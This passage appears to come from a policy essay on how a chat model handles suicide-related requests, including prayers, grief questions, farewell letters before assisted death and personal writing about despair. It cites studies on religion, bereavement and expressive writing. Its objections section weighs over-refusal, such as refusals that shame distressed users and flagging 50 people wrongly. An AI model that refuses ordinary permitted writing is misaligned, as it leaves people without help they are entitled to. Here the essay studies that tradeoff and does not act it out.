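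Questions about religious death deserve full answers too. Sallekhana, or santhara, is a Jain vow of fasting to death. Jains generally reserve it for the end of life and distinguish it from suicide, though critics reject that distinction. India's Rajasthan High Court ruled against the practice in 2015, and the country's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within weeks. An answer on martyrdom can explain that many religious thinkers honour people who are killed for their faith but condemn those who seek death.

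The model can describe such beliefs and attribute them to the people who hold them. If the user asks whether their own fast would count, the model should ask about their health and whether they want to die. It should also decline to write a sermon urging real people to fast to death, as Paul Mackenzie did at Shakahola.

### What religious belief has to do with suicide risk

A policy that treated religious language as a warning sign would flag many people whose faith may be helping them. Poorolajal, Goudarzi and colleagues (2021), in *Relationship of Religion with Suicidal Ideation, Suicide Plan, Suicide Attempt*, pooled 63 observational studies with about eight million participants. Religious people had 17% lower odds of suicidal ideation than nonbelievers, 16% lower odds of an attempt and 69% lower odds of dying by suicide. The last figure comes from only eight studies, and its confidence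 interval runs from 28% to 86%. Results varied widely between studies, and none can rule out that despair leads people to abandon their faith.

The pattern among young people is similar. Kyriakopoulos, Cheimaras and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical research updates*, summarise a review of 61 studies of people aged 10 to 25. About 67% of the studies found only protective links, or protective links alongside null results, while 8% found links with higher risk. The rest found mixed results or no association. These counts don't measure how large the benefit is.

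Some groups show the opposite pattern. *Religious affiliation and suicidality among college students in China* surveyed 11,407 students and found that Christians had about three times the odds of a past suicide attempt after adjustment for other risk factors. Muslims had slightly lower suicidality. *Religious Coping, Hopelessness, and Suicide Ideation in Subjects with First-Episode Major Depression* cites a study of depressed patients in which those with a religious affiliation were more likely to have attempted suicide. Distress may have led some of these people to religion, or belonging to a minority faith may have caused strain.

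It is also unclear which part of religion protects people against suicide. *Including the ‘Spiritual’ Within Mental Health Care in the UK* raises two possibilities, the company of other believers and the rules of the religion. Belief in an afterlife can discourage suicide or contribute to it. Some of the older patients interviewed for *Protective factors against suicide among young-old Chinese outpatients* said that one reason not to kill themselves was that suicide would follow them into their next life. *The Role of Spirituality and Religiosity in the Maintenance and Recovery*, a review of research on psychosis, describes some patients whose desire to be with God had contributed to a suicide attempt, and others whose faith had helped them resist despair.

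These studies suggest a risk in religious stories written by a chat model. A congregation promises heaven, but it also forbids suicide, and its members notice when someone is missing. A model that writes only about heaven may give the user the part of a faith that makes death attractive without the parts that protect against suicide. This is an inference, since none of the studies tested chatbots.

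### Prayers and questions from the bereaved

If a dying patient asks for a prayer about heaven, the model should write one in the language of the patient's own tradition. Belief in life after death exists in almost every established religion, and *Sociodemographic variations of belief in life after death across 22 Countries* cites research linking it to lower anxiety and depression. The prayer doesn't need a helpline number or a disclaimer about whether heaven exists. If the patient asks instead for a prayer for the courage to die sooner, the model should ask what has become unbearable and encourage the patient to tell the care team, who can often treat pain and fear.

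A mother whose son died by suicide may ask the model whether he is at peace. She is asking about a death that has already happened. The model doesn't know the answer and should say so gently. It can ask what she believes and tell her what her tradition teaches. In its Catechism, for example, the Catholic Church teaches believers not to despair of the salvation of people who have taken their own lives. In *Beliefs About Causes and Cures of Prolonged Grief Disorder*, refugees said that believing the dead are in a better place eases grief. *The Role of Spirituality during Suicide Bereavement* found that belief in a higher power helped some people make sense of a suicide.

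The same comfort carries a risk for her. *Understanding the influence of suicide bereavement on the cognitive availability of suicide* (Jones, Quayle and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 20 British adults who had lost someone to suicide and had persistent thoughts about the death. Six said that a wish to be reunited with the person who had died had contributed to their own suicidal intent. One of the six was unsure whether there was an afterlife. Twelve participants said the suffering they had seen made them determined not to inflict it on anyone else, and some felt torn between the two. Because the researchers recruited only people with persistent thoughts about the death, these proportions don't apply to all bereaved people.

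A good reply to the mother can therefore say that her son was loved and, in the terms of her faith, that his pain is over, but it should not suggest that suicide brought him peace. The model should also ask how she is coping and whether she has had thoughts of dying or of joining him.

If the son is alive and suicidal, the model should treat the mother's question about peace as an emergency. In *Insight Into the Role of Protestant Christianity*, a study of people living with a suicidal relative, those who were sure the relative would go to heaven were more accepting of a possible suicide. Reassurance about heaven could weaken a parent's resolve to get help, so the model should focus on the son's safety.

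### When the text is the user's own goodbye

Suppose a user asks for a poem about peace an hour after writing that nothing will ever improve. Peace could mean sleep, an end to a family quarrel or death. The model should refer to the earlier message and ask directly about suicide before it writes anything. If the user says no and seems to want calm, it can write about a peaceful moment in life, such as the first quiet evening after a hard month. A "no" doesn't prove that the user is safe, so the model should still avoid images of leaving or vanishing. If the user says yes, the poem can wait while the model helps them contact someone who can be with them.

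A companion character should never promise to reunite with the user after death. The promise is false, because the character exists only in the conversation, and the user may love the character making it. It also gives a reason to die to someone who may already long for one, as the bereaved people in Jones and colleagues' study did. The model should step out of the role, explain why, and ask what has made reunion feel urgent, including when it is playing the user's dead brother. The widow's letter about the garden can recall the marriage and her husband's hopes for her coming year, as long as it doesn't invite her to join him.

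Austin Gordon's request shows why models should take particular care when a user asks them to rewrite a favourite book. A user who asks to turn a childhood story into a goodbye to the world is referring to their own death, even if nothing else in the conversation suggests risk. The model should decline to write the farewell, say plainly that the request sounds like a goodbye, and ask about suicide. It can talk about what the original meant to the user and who used to read it to them.

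A terminally ill father could ask for almost the same thing so that his daughter has something to read after he dies. The model should write it, because his death is coming anyway and the book is for her. The book should tell her truthfully what will continue, including the people who will look after her.

Models should give generous help to a user who wants to write about surviving a crisis, even though the story is about the user's own near-death. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled randomised trials of personal recovery stories. In the main analysis, which covered 633 vulnerable people in six trials, suicidal ideation fell by 0.22 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups. The effect was small, and the trials tracked it for at most four weeks. Willingness to seek help did not clearly change.

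Those trials tested stories about suicidal thoughts that included no fatal or near-fatal act. A model that follows them would spend little of the story on the crisis and much more on what helped afterwards. It should introduce that help early, because the user may close the chat before the end. The ending doesn't have to be cheerful. Young people who helped design the campaign in *Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People* asked for stories of others who had coped, and participants in *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India* valued examples of real people. If the crisis is recent, the model should ask whether the user is safe now.

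### A farewell letter before an assisted death

Several places have recently made assisted dying lawful for some people. In July 2026, Jersey became the first jurisdiction in the British Isles to do so, although its service is not due to start until late 2027 (Curphey, *Assisted dying has been legalised in the first jurisdiction*, 2026). Applicants there must have an informed wish to die and a terminal illness with a life expectancy of six months, or twelve for a neurodegenerative disease (Irish Times, *Assisted dying close to becoming law in Jersey*, 2026). The Isle of Man's law received Royal Assent in October (Curphey, *Isle of Man’s Assisted Dying Bill granted Royal Assent*, 2026). An Illinois law is already in force, and AP's *She lived to see ‘Deb’s law’ take effect* (2026) describes Deb Robertson, a terminally ill campaigner who had hoped to live to see it take effect.

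A farewell letter before such a death is about the user's own death and draws on their life, and the user is choosing the death, not just waiting for it. But the letter doesn't have to give a reason to die. Someone with weeks to live may want to thank a sister or tell a son what he was like as a small boy, and the model should help with that. It should leave out any claim that the death is noble or will be best for the family. The person doesn't legally need a chatbot's approval, and arguments for the decision could make it harder for them to change their mind.

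The model can't inspect medical records, and someone in a suicidal crisis could invent an assisted death to get the letter. It can ask what the illness is, what the doctors have agreed and who will be there. If the person names no illness or doctor, or wants to keep the plan secret from everyone involved in their care, the model should decline the letter and treat the conversation as a crisis. Someone whose assisted death has been lawfully approved may still be under pressure to go through with it. If a user writes that their family is tired of caring for them, the model should say that this is something to tell the doctor before anything else happens.

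Belgium and the Netherlands also allow assisted dying for some people whose suffering is psychiatric. Letters from these people might look exactly like those from people in a suicidal crisis. A model should probably leave such a letter for the person and their care team to write, though this is unfair to someone who has completed a long and lawful assessment.

### What writing about despair can do

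Goethe, who lived to 82, drew on his own unhappy love for an engaged woman in *Werther*. He recalled in his autobiography that finishing the novel relieved him, but that some readers thought they should act the story out. Writing about despair can therefore affect someone differently from reading about it, and a chat user both writes and reads.

Experiments offer only modest support for writing as a remedy. In *Does Writing About Suicidal Thoughts and Feelings Reduce Them?*, Kovac and Range (2002) recruited 121 American students with signs of suicidality. The students wrote for 20 minutes on four days, either about traumatic events or about harmless topics. Six weeks later, the groups did not differ in suicidality or depression. In an earlier study of grief, *Writing Projects* (Kovac and Range, 2000), people who wrote about a loved one's suicide later reported less of the grief specific to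 suicide, but no less grief in general.

Research on expressive writing outside the context of suicide is also mixed. *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience* describes small to medium psychological benefits overall but notes that mood can worsen immediately after writing. *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* cites a meta-analysis that found no lasting effect on depression, although more sessions and more specific topics produced larger effects.

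These findings give a company no reason to promote dark writing as treatment and little reason to forbid it. People in the studies chose their own words, and nobody offered them a more beautiful reason for dying when they got stuck. A model that helps someone write about despair should mostly ask questions and edit, because the evidence on expressive writing no longer applies if the model also supplies the ideas.

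### Objections

An adult may choose to die, and suicide is legal in many countries. Someone who has thought about it for years may see a refusal as an insult, especially when the model will write the same argument for a novelist. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

The best reply is that respecting a choice doesn't require anyone to supply reasons for it. The user can still read Seneca, discuss the ethics of suicide and write the text alone. Suicidal intent often passes, and a model that argues for death during a crisis may strengthen a wish that would otherwise have been gone a week later. Persuasion by a companion chatbot that can keep arguing indefinitely also makes the choice less clearly the user's own. This reply is weakest for someone who has a settled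 wish to die and is not in crisis. The policy restricts that person to protect others, because a model can't reliably tell them apart, and the reply doesn't answer this part of the objection.

A second objection is that a model cannot know what a user is thinking. In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 people who ask for a poem about peace are considering suicide, and a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It would flag about 59 people, 50 of them wrongly. Refusing all 59 would be hard to defend, but asking each of them a kind question would barely inconvenience the 50.

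A request for a story that presents the user's own death as transcendence is easier to identify when it includes a goodbye in the user's own name. Disguised requests are still hard to identify, because a user with no visible signs of risk can ask for a story about an invented widower and privately read it as advice.

Distressed writers may also feel shut out. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models' refusals were more caring on suicide and self-harm than on other harmful subjects, yet around 40% still expressed a negative stance. People with suicidal thoughts may already feel ashamed. Refusing a text should do less harm if the model offers another and stays in the conversation. Goel and colleagues' results also suggest that clear guidance can make models both safer and less likely to refuse. Some writers will still feel rejected, especially if the model declines a piece they have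 worked on for days.

If people learn that a model will refuse to write them a poem once they mention suicide, they may stop mentioning it. A model can make this less likely by giving more attention and help to users who are honest, and by applying the same limits to a personal goodbye whether or not the user has admitted to being at risk. Someone who disguises their own situation as a fictional character's would at least get a story about an invented person that includes doubt and other ways out, which is safer than a personalised rationale for dying. But the model would lose the chance to ask about the danger, and no wording of the policy can fully prevent that.

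Critics may consider any leniency toward minors too much. Teenagers often reveal less than they feel, and many use chatbots unsupervised. A stricter version of the policy is reasonable for them, with no role-play in which a character dies by suicide, no companion romance, and an earlier effort to involve a trusted adult. A complete ban would go too far, because it would deny a 15-year-old an essay on *Werther*, a prayer for a dying grandmother, and help writing about how they got through last winter.

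Age checks limit what any such rule can do. Anthropic requires users of its app to confirm that they are 18 or over, reviews accounts whose users say they are younger, and disables those it confirms belong to minors. A teenager who mentions being 15 in the middle of a crisis could later lose the account they used to ask for help, and others could learn to hide their age. When a model has reason to think a user may be a minor, it should apply the stricter rules at once and help them reach an adult before anyone closes the account. A teenager who gives no sign of their age will still get the rules for adults, so the objection has force against any product that minors can easily access.
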